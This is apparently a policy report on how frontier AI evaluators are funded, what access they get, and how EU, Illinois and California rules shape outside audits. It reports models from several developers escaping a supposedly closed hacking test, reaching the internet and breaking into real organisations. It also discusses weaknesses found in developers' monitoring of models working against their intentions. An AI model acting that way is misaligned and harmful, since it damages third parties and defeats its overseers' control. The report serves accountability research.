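| Hugging Face investigation (July to August) | OpenAI | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Six days on site, messages and transcripts | OpenAI could redact; the evaluators could say whether it mattered | Detailed public account of the attack |
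| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July to August) | Agreed with OpenAI | METR takes no money from developers | Internal code, documents and some staff | Summary only; evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions | New weaknesses found; fixes unverified |
| Accenture at Anthropic (from September) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | No settled standard when announced | Work announced; METR also in talks |
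| Four evaluators at OpenAI (from November) | OpenAI | METR takes no money; unclear for the others | Different for each, with limits on staff and systems | Apollo can explain redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Dispute over Altman's promise |

### The developers' reasons for limits

The developers' most obvious concern is that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. An evaluator working inside the company may also overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Buyer concentration increases this risk because the same few evaluators work for the same few rivals. In 2026, for example, METR handled confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

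*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mainly by policy researchers, suggests that evaluators could work in supervised rooms, on the company's own devices, and agree not to join a competitor for a set period. The United States has a comparable rule for some senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might in some ways be less risky than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

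A waiting period would make recruitment harder, though, because a researcher who has to give up a year of possible employment at a frontier developer may want more money or choose another job.

Security is also a legitimate concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on site can reduce such risks because the evaluator doesn't need to connect to unreleased models over the internet. OpenAI's pilot used escorts and devices that stayed in the building, which help protect the company's systems and files. Security is a weaker reason for limiting which employees an evaluator may speak to.

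Developers may also fear lawsuits. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an AI evaluator's notes. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other alleged losses of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers and evaluators can agree in advance how to respond to a court's demands, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that companies will mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would offer little assurance.

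METR has responded to limits on access by saying that some questions can't be answered without it. In October, it said that outside researchers who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The policy researchers would go further and require developers to give evaluators any relevant information they request unless they have, and explain, a specific reason to refuse. Under OpenAI's approach, the parties agree on a list at the start and the evaluator has to ask for anything beyond it. The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected, because the evidence it needs next probably won't be on the list.

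None of these concerns gives a developer a good reason to hide that it removed something. A note saying that a redaction weakens a conclusion doesn't reveal trade secrets or help hackers. The Hugging Face report and Apollo's agreement both allow such notes, so OpenAI evidently doesn't consider them too dangerous.

### What a few willing developers can show

Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, handled confidential material and published findings that embarrassed the companies, so even these few cases show that such work is possible. The evaluators found new weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems, which shows that a developer's own staff can miss problems that one or two outsiders find in three weeks.

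We can't tell from two tests how common such weaknesses are. Even if evaluators found new ones in only half of all reviews, there would be a one-in-four chance of finding them in both of the first two. The developers also volunteered, and a company with worse monitoring might have refused, in which case these results would make the industry look too safe. Or perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI invited outsiders because they already suspected problems, and the industry is safer than these results suggest.

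The cases also depend heavily on METR, which took part in four of the five that had produced an outcome by early November. METR has an established reputation and can work without developers' fees. A smaller evaluator that needed the money might accept tighter limits on what it could publish, and we might never hear about those limits.

These cases also cannot show how much it matters who pays, because METR takes no money from developers and Accenture's work has only just begun. If Anthropic's talks with METR succeed, it will have one evaluator that it pays, Accenture, and another with separate funding, METR. That could provide a first paired test, like the one that bond ratings offered in the 1970s. Readers could compare the two evaluators' reports on the same systems and see whether Accenture found less to criticise, though any difference could also reflect the evaluators' skills or Accenture's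 sales partnership.

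## How evaluation organisations have financed themselves

METR can work inside a developer without charging because donors pay its staff. Other evaluators have raised money from investors, sold software or joined larger companies. Most of these arrangements make an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees but also give someone else influence over it.

### METR's donors

METR, an American charity, reported $13.6 million in contributions in its tax filing for 2024, available through ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions made up 99.7% of its income, and the rest came from investments. METR earned nothing from selling services, consistent with its refusal to take AI companies' money.

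METR spent $8.2 million that year, about half of it on pay. It had $5.4 million left, which would have covered about eight more months at the same rate, though donors may have set some of it aside for particular projects.

Much of METR's early money came through one programme. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, an initiative that brings donors together to support large projects (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). That was more than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so some of it must have counted towards later years. Several donors may fund such a programme, but METR would still have had a large funding gap to fill if the programme had ended.

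METR's finances are much stronger now. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). That is more than five times its 2024 contributions, but donors may pay it over several years. Spread over three years, it would be about $24 million a year. That would cover METR's full-time staff, who number fewer than 50, even if each cost $400,000 a year including overheads.

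METR has also become stricter about whose money it accepts, and now refuses all donations from employees of AI developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. Under that limit, developers' employees could have given METR up to $6.8 million in 2024.

Donors want to know what their money achieves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with helping METR hire researchers from leading PhD programmes and move contractors into permanent jobs. It also describes METR's findings about rogue deployments and links to a *New York Times* profile of METR. An evaluator that relies on donors may find it easier to raise money for a striking new investigation than for a routine check that finds nothing wrong.

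### When one donor gives nearly everything

METR's *Why donate?* presents having a wide range of donors as a way to protect METR's independence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models on difficult mathematics, has a much narrower funding base. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million, or 96%.

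If we treat donors as customers, Epoch's donations have a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration, of about 9,100. An evaluator with four equal customers would score 2,500. An evaluator that refuses developers' money can therefore depend more on one organisation than it would if it sold tests to several developers. But a donor has no model of its own being tested, so it has less reason to punish an evaluator for criticising one.

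Epoch does take developers' money, though. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as for governments and investment firms, so its total income is probably less concentrated than its donations. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its customers. If it succeeds, it avoids the trap of accepting a price below cost in exchange for access. But Epoch doesn't list its fees, so we can't tell whether developers pay that much.

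Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies. It says these investments would give it more to spend if AI turned out to matter most, but it also gains when the industry does well.

### Apollo starts selling software

Apollo Research used to combine donations with contracts from governments and frontier developers. According to its *18-month update* (2024), at the end of 2024 it was keeping about nine months' spending in reserve and aimed never to fall below six. It was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring donations of $1 million or more. Its leaders spent so much time fundraising that they had less for technical work and management, and Apollo wanted more money to raise its "uncompetitive" salaries.

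Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, saying that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round. Donors still help pay for Apollo's policy work and some of its research.

The new company bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Donors had funded the nonprofit, so too low a price would have given investors some of the value of those gifts.

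Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission above other considerations. The first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who says developers have all the bargaining power. A board of six would have two. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats on either board, so the other directors could outvote them if the board decides by simple majority.

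Apollo's first product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and can block dangerous actions as they happen. Any company that uses coding agents might want it, so Apollo could gain many customers besides the few frontier developers. With more customers, Apollo could more easily withstand losing a developer's business after a critical report.

But the product creates a new conflict of interest. Apollo's evaluations can persuade companies that agents need monitoring, and Apollo now sells monitoring. Its agreement with OpenAI covers whether OpenAI would notice a model working against its developers' intentions. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate could help Apollo sell its own. There is no public evidence that this has affected Apollo's judgment, but readers have reason to ask how Apollo reached its conclusions.

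Evaluations compete with Apollo's other research as well as with its product. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as the "second priority" in its research on scheming, after work on how the behaviour arises. Apollo's stated reason is that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It still runs evaluations, and it later agreed to put six people inside OpenAI. But an evaluator can grow quickly without offering many more evaluations.

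### Vals and the market beyond developers

Vals AI has moved further towards selling to ordinary businesses. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. In August, its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, announced $40 million in new investment at a $400 million valuation (*Series A*, 2026). The venture capital firm a16z led the round.

Some companies use Vals to decide which AI model to buy. They have good reason to want strict tests, because they will lose money if they choose a model that doesn't work. In this part of its business, the companies that rely on the results pay Vals, rather than the company being tested. This is closer to how bond ratings worked before agencies began charging issuers.

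But developers remain important. Krishnan says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals in documents about their models, although a citation doesn't show that a developer paid. He also says Vals's revenue has grown to eight times its 2025 total and its number of customers has doubled. If both figures cover the same period, the average customer now pays about four times as much.

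This could mean that Vals depends more on its largest customers than it did before. For example, a company could grow from ten customers paying $100,000 each to 20 customers paying $8 million in total, with one of them paying $5 million. That customer would account for over 60% of revenue, even though the number of customers had doubled. Without a breakdown of Vals's revenue, we can't tell whether anything similar has happened.

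Business customers also care about different risks. A law firm may pay to find out whether a model can draft a contract, but it has little use for a test of whether the model can help design a virus. Vals has used some of its new resources to release a hacking benchmark and, with the cloud company CoreWeave, an index of how far AI can improve itself. An evaluation company can fund safety work with profits from other tests, but its investors may object if that work becomes expensive.

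Gray Swan, an AI security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, has raised $40 million to strengthen its ties with frontier developers and, according to its plans, to support other businesses that use AI. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards name the company as an evaluator.

### Irregular's money and customers

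Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Sequoia Capital invested $30 million, and a second round of about $50 million followed a few weeks later, according to Calcalist. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced the combined $80 million and said it already had millions in annual revenue. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, the company was worth $450 million at the time and had about 35 employees by August 2026.

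Irregular's $80 million in investment means it doesn't depend on its next contract to keep operating. If each of its 35 employees cost $300,000 a year, the money would last more than seven years without any sales. Few small evaluators could withstand the loss of a major customer so easily.

Investors expect growth in return. If they wanted Irregular's value to triple to $1.35 billion, and buyers of such companies paid ten times annual revenue, Irregular would need $135 million in annual sales, or about $34 million from each of four developers. It would have to sell far more to those developers or find many other customers. Venture capital can therefore free a company from immediate pressure while making a large future contract with a developer more attractive.

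Irregular has at least some influence beyond its paying customers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* says that Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, one of Irregular's evaluation frameworks. Sequoia owns part of Irregular and wants it to look influential, and Anthropic and the government may use SOLVE without paying for it.

### One faulty set-up at four developers

In 2026, Irregular's tests let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reach the internet and break into real systems. The models were supposed to practise hacking in a closed environment, and at least some of them had been told they had no internet access.

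One of OpenAI's models compromised a real website that shared its practice target's name. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and that one of the models uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May.

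According to Globes, Anthropic discovered the problem first. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, and Anthropic went public at the end of that month. OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, but Google didn't confirm its incident until 18 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue. Until then, readers could easily have thought that several developers had each lost control of a model for different reasons.

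When developers share a supplier, such accidents affect all of them at once, but don't necessarily become more common. Suppose every supplier has a 10% chance of making a serious error in a year, and an error affects all its customers. If four developers use different suppliers, there is a 34% chance that at least one will have a problem, but only a 0.01% chance that all four will. If they share a supplier, there is a 10% chance that all four will have a problem and a 90% chance that none will. In both cases, an average of 0.4 developers are affected each year.

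Sharing a supplier also made it easier to pass on a warning. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. If each developer had used a different evaluator, Anthropic's discovery might not have led anyone to check Meta's tests.

But the public still depended on each developer to disclose the problem. In August, Irregular refused to say whether the problem had affected any other customers. An evaluator that works for several rivals probably has to keep each one's information confidential, so it may know that a problem is widespread long before it can say so publicly.

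OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident during a UK AISI test, so government testers can have trouble containing a model too. Irregular's case is unusual mainly because one mistake affected so many developers.

### Did the errors cost Irregular business?

OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were continuing to work with Irregular while they investigated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month with results from Irregular's tests, though OpenAI and Irregular may have agreed on that work before the problem became known. Meta and Google don't seem to have said whether they will keep using Irregular.

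Even OpenAI and Anthropic could have bought less without announcing it. Measuring the damage would require Irregular's orders from before and after July, which it doesn't publish. Potential new customers may also have decided not to buy, which would be even harder to detect.

The developers have probably been patient partly because Irregular would be hard to replace. Globes says few organisations can run advanced hacking tests and names only METR and Apollo besides Irregular. METR doesn't sell its services to developers, and Apollo specialises in testing for deception. This scarcity seems to have protected Irregular from its powerful customers, but it can also protect an evaluator that makes serious mistakes.

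Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. If he is right, developers may share some responsibility, since they often decide how long evaluators get. But Lahav stands to benefit from this explanation, and he has disclosed few technical details. He also said Irregular fixed the problem the same day "everything happened". He may have meant the day someone discovered it, because Irregular didn't tell the developers until late July.

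### Evaluators that changed owners

A small evaluator can also get financial security by selling itself to a larger company. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026 and completed the purchase in March. Faculty had about 400 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the price, but BusinessCloud (2026) puts it at more than $1 billion.

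That price is a poor guide to what an AI evaluator is worth. Faculty advised companies and governments on many uses of AI, and its customers included Britain's health service, the Ministry of Defence and OpenAI, as The Stack (2026) reports. Its contract with UK AISI was tiny compared with the sale price. Accenture also got a new chief technology officer, Faculty's co-founder Marc Warner, and a product that combines business data.

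Faculty had enough other customers to survive without frontier developers, so it did not need rescuing when it joined Accenture. The move made it part of a larger business but also tied it to Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic.

When a developer buys an evaluation company, the company's tests for that developer no longer count as outside evaluations. OpenAI, for example, bought Promptfoo, whose software looks for security weaknesses in AI applications. Promptfoo can still do useful tests for OpenAI, but other developers may hesitate to use it, as Meta's rivals had reason to avoid Scale AI.

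The prospect of an acquisition, like the one Goodfire turned down, can also tempt an evaluator to go easy on a possible buyer. An agreement not to sell the company to a tested developer for several years would reduce that temptation, but it might also make investors less willing to invest.

### How each route changes an evaluator's dependence

| Source of money | Examples | Effect on dependence on developers | New source of pressure |
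|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR, Epoch AI | Evaluator can refuse fees but still needs access | Donors can leave or change their priorities |
| Venture capital | Irregular, Vals, Gray Swan | Evaluator can survive for longer without a particular contract | Investors expect rapid growth and may want a sale |
| Product sales | Apollo | More customers, if companies outside the field buy the product | Findings can help sell the product |
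| Wider customers | Vals, Faculty before its sale | Each developer provides a smaller share of income | Business customers may not want tests for severe risks |
| Public contracts | SecureBio | Money comes from someone other than the tested company | A few large contracts can end at the same time |
| Sale of the firm | Faculty, Promptfoo | A larger owner can cover losses, but a developer's ownership ends independence | The new owner has its own commercial interests |

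None of these funding sources guarantees access to an unreleased model, but an evaluator with wealthy donors or many business customers can more easily refuse bad terms.

Donations and a broad customer base protect an evaluator's independence in different ways. A donor can pay for tests that nobody would buy, such as a search for a danger that would embarrass the whole industry. Business customers are less likely to fund that work, but a hundred of them are less likely than a single donor to stop paying all at once. An evaluator with both sources of income would be safer than one that relied on only one, if it could explain to donors why they should support a profitable business.

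### How long a reserve lasts

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask what will happen after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" The answer depends on the evaluator's savings as well as how many customers it has.

Suppose an evaluator spends $3 million a year. Four customers each pay $750,000, which exactly covers its costs, and it has $1 million in reserve. If one customer leaves and the evaluator neither replaces it nor cuts costs, it loses $62,500 a month:

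$1,000,000 / $62,500 = 16 months

An evaluator with two equal customers receives $1.5 million from each. If one left, the evaluator would be short $125,000 a month and its reserve would last only eight months. The same would happen to the evaluator with four customers if two left at the same time.

Sixteen months may be enough to find a new developer or win a public contract, but finding new funding in eight months is much harder because public tenders are slow and new donors can take time to persuade. If the evaluator waited six months before cutting its spending, it would have only $250,000 left.

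Relying on a few donors can be worse. Coefficient Giving gave 96% of the donations that Epoch lists. If one donor provided that share of the $3 million and then left, the reserve would run out in just over four months. Epoch itself may last much longer on its own reserves and fees.

Under Apollo's former minimum of six months' spending, this evaluator would hold a reserve of $1.5 million, enough to cover the loss of one of four equal customers for two years. But if its fees exceeded its costs by only 5%, it would save $150,000 a year and need ten years to build that reserve from nothing. Low prices can therefore affect independence long after a test is over, because they leave an evaluator with less time to recover if a critical report loses it a customer.

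### The missing failures

Most of these organisations have recently raised money, and even Irregular seems to have kept at least two of its major customers after a serious mistake. They may make the field look financially stronger than it is, because successful evaluators announce their funding and appear in system cards, while one that runs out of money may just stop updating its website. An organisation may also keep its name after its staff have moved on to other work.

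Any claim about evaluators' survival rate would need a full list of evaluators, including those that closed or changed direction. Suppose 30 evaluators enter the field and ten close. If a web search finds 18 of the 20 survivors but only two of the ten that closed, the survival rate appears to be 90% when it is really 67%.

A researcher could start such a list from old system cards, noting every outside evaluator named in a given year and checking which still did the work three years later. This would miss groups that never got access to an unreleased model, and those groups may have been the most likely to fail. Grant records and losing bids for public contracts could help identify some of them. The researcher would also have to decide how to count Promptfoo, which found a buyer for the company but stopped being an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models.

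## Laws and funding proposals that would change who pays or who chooses

Donors, investors and business customers can make an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees, but unlike legislators, they can't order a developer to give evaluators access. By autumn 2026, the European Union, Illinois and California had adopted rules on outside evaluation. The rules differ in who must commission the work, who picks the evaluator, who pays, and who sees the result.

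### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models create. In July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice to help developers comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary, so its duties apply only to developers that sign it.

Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The developer finds the evaluator and presumably pays, since the appendix doesn't assign payment to anyone else.

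The code requires that the evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify how much income from one developer counts as financial dependence. On a strict reading, an evaluator that earns a quarter of its income from each of four developers might not be allowed to test any of them.

A developer can skip outside tests if the new model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores can't be noticeably higher than the earlier model's, so a flagship model would rarely qualify. A developer can also skip outside tests if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

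The think tank interface had proposed something similar, with outside assessment as the default and an exemption only after a four-week search. It argued this would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. But a call that offers little money may attract nobody, and the AI Office would then have to work out whether evaluators were unavailable or unwilling to accept the terms. The code does require developers to provide adequate access and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, five times what SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra.

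The AI Office receives the developer's report on the model. The public may get only a high-level summary, which developers should publish when needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The Commission's own evaluators

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to choose experts from a standing list, appoint members of its scientific panel, or use a procurement procedure. The developer can object to an expert but doesn't choose one. The regulation doesn't charge the developer for the work, so the Commission would presumably pay.

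Under these rules, the Commission can also demand access to source code, model weights and everything the developer's employees can use. It can set a deadline and make the developer turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. If it did, the Commission might struggle to find experienced experts, because many of them have worked with developers.

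In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute calls the draft's independence criteria weaker than those of other European agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years. Uuk also warns that a focus on formal contracts could miss research funding and computing access arrangements. Such a focus might also miss METR's free tokens.

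Uuk proposed letting people move directly from AI developers into evaluation until August 2028, because qualified candidates are scarce. After that, experts would be ineligible if they had a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. Experts would also have to wait a year after an appointment before joining a developer.

The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, which the draft didn't. Uuk had also recommended requiring the Commission to publish a summary of the findings, but the regulation doesn't require that, so taxpayers could pay for an evaluation and never learn what it found.

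### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will soon require large AI developers to undergo outside audits, ending the situation NPR described, in which no law obliges a developer to hire an outside evaluator. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 the state became the third in America to adopt safety rules for these developers and the first to require such audits. The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

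The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so a developer that carefully followed a weak plan might get a good report.

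The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the act doesn't define that phrase. It could cover only shares and similar stakes, or also a sales partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. The audit clause also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor the following year.

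The act does more to improve access and publication. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, although a developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets, security and public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, by contrast, the company can block a publication without giving a reason.

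Even the state isn't guaranteed a complete copy of the report. The developer sends a redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and can keep permitted redactions in place if those officials request the report. Any auditor's notes that reach them are exempt from freedom of information requests.

Yearly audits may also be too infrequent for this industry. OpenAI released three flagship models between April and September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

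### California's verifiers

California has created an official status for evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the nonprofit that has pushed for such laws, as the bill's source.

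The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This should make it harder for a developer to buy a verifier's goodwill with an inflated fee. But if a few powerful buyers have already pushed market rates down, the rule won't raise verifiers' pay.

California's independence criteria resemble the European code's, but they mention only operational and management dependence, not financial dependence. One criterion is instead whether the verifier ensures that financial relationships don't affect its judgment, which is much harder to check than a company's share of the verifier's income.

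Developers may have a legal reason to use the system. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, a court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their assessments.

A companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a 2025 version that would have charged auditors a fee to enrol.

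### Federal promises and federal law

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so any of the six companies that signed it could abandon its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator without breaking the law.

A federal law might eventually replace the Illinois audits, but the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, wouldn't automatically do so if it passed. The Illinois act lets a developer follow a federal rule instead only if that rule requires substantially equivalent or stricter independent audits. However, Congress could override state law with weaker requirements.

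| Rule and status | Who must commission an evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 (released 2025) | Developers that sign, with exceptions | Developer | Presumably the developer | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Commission evaluations (rules in force since August 2026) | Nobody, but the Commission can | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Commission, with no duty to publish findings |
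| Illinois SB 315 (signed; audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, every year | Developer | Developer, if the auditor charges | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813 (signed; criteria due by 2028) | Nobody | Whoever decides to hire a verifier | Assessed company may pay | No duty to publish assessments |
| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

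### More demand from the same customers

Requiring developers to be audited creates work for auditors but no new customers if each developer still picks and pays its own auditor. Of these rules, only the Commission's powers clearly take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

The Illinois duty may still raise prices, because a developer can't satisfy it by testing in-house. In the earlier example of a $500,000 test that cost the evaluator $100,000, taking away the in-house alternative would raise the price from $130,000 to $220,000. But the developer could also hire a different auditor. If a rival offered the same work for $110,000, the developer would gain $390,000 by switching, and the original auditor could charge only:

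$100,000 + 0.3 × ($500,000 − $390,000 − $100,000) = $103,000

The audit duty will help auditors most if few qualify. Accounting firms may find it fairly easy to enter this market, since the Illinois act requires experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. A firm could meet that condition by hiring a small evaluator as a subcontractor.

Whether auditors become more independent depends on how much of their income comes from the company they are judging. Suppose four developers account for 40, 30, 20 and 10% of spending on outside evaluations, and an evaluator's income is split the same way:

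| Change | Largest developer's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 3,000 |
| A law doubles every developer's spending | 40% | 3,000 |
| A government spends as much as the four developers combined | 20% | 3,250 |
| One independent fund pays for everything | 0% | 10,000 |

In the simple version of DeAngelo's argument, an evaluator gains from hiding a finding when the chance of exposure is lower than the share of its profits that comes from the developer. Doubling demand leaves that threshold at 40% for the largest developer. Government spending cuts it to 20%, even though buyer concentration rises slightly. Whether the tested company is a buyer matters more for independence than the number of buyers.

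### A fund that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which does evaluation work and might benefit from such a fund.

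Four contributors would provide the fund with between $40 million and $200 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised an average of at least $200 million a year to build capacity for embedded evaluation, so together they already plan to spend more than the fund would. But they haven't yet given anyone else control of that money. Anthropic has said that pooled or government sources should eventually pay for the work.

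The strongest objection is that developers could influence how the fund is run. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help start it. If contributions remained voluntary, a company that provided 40% of the money could threaten to stop contributing after a harsh report. The fund's managers might become as cautious as an evaluator that fears losing a customer.

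Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. They would also give evaluators a protected channel for reporting interference, and would penalise companies that retaliate. I doubt this would be enough without a legal duty to contribute, because a company could escape the penalties by leaving the fund. Fixed contributions for several years would give the fund some protection.

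A single fund would also be a monopsony (the only buyer), so if it minimized its costs, it could pay evaluators even less than competing developers do. A nonprofit fund could instead set fees that cover the full cost of the work, as the central pool did in the Gujarat experiment. Developers that jointly decided what to pay evaluators might also break competition law, which is another reason for the fund to be managed independently.

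Koivula and Tlaie use TÜV, the German system of safety inspection, as their historical model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But business owners have an interest in preventing explosions on their own premises, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company that developed it.

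### Letting someone else assign the evaluator

A fund is one way to take the choice of evaluator away from developers. A regulator could also assign an evaluator and still bill the developer, or an insurer could choose one before agreeing to cover a developer's losses. The insurer would have a good reason to want strict tests, though Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be too widespread and interconnected for ordinary insurance. They also think insurance would need stronger liability laws to work well.

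The main obstacle to assignment is the shortage of qualified evaluators. Suppose six organisations can test a model for dangerous virology capabilities. If three have worked for the developer in the past year and two are busy, the regulator has only one candidate. That candidate could demand a high price or make serious mistakes without much fear of losing the work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or use subcontractors, so that each doesn't need every skill. A biology group, for example, could work with a firm that understands computer security. Reliable demand should also attract new evaluators, although training people for this work can take years. Uuk wants the Commission to fund independent evaluators and training programmes.

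A regulator could start by assigning evaluators for a small part of the work. For example, a developer might keep its usual evaluator while the regulator chose a second one to repeat a few important tests. That would need fewer evaluators than replacing every developer's chosen evaluator, and readers could compare the two sets of results.

### Public money

If a government pays, the evaluator has less reason to please the developer. The government can also give the evaluator it chooses a legal right of access, which a private fund couldn't do by itself. UK AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 shows why such a right matters.

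If one government pays for nearly all evaluations, it can decide which risks deserve attention. It may want to protect a successful domestic company, or its security agencies may prefer to keep a discovery about hacking secret. A change of government could also end the funding. An evaluator that depends on the state might be as reluctant to criticise official policy as one that depends on OpenAI is to criticise OpenAI.

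Several governments could share the work, and donors could continue to pay for tests that no government wants. A duty to publish findings would make political interference easier to notice. A government could also charge developers a compulsory levy and let an independent body spend the money. Developers then couldn't stop paying after a bad report, and politicians wouldn't have to approve every evaluation.

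### Assurance levels and safeguards

A buyer can also influence an evaluation by paying for a shallow one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely more on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company, and at level 4 they could rule out any serious deception by it.

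The paper recommends level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI generally. It recommends that the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

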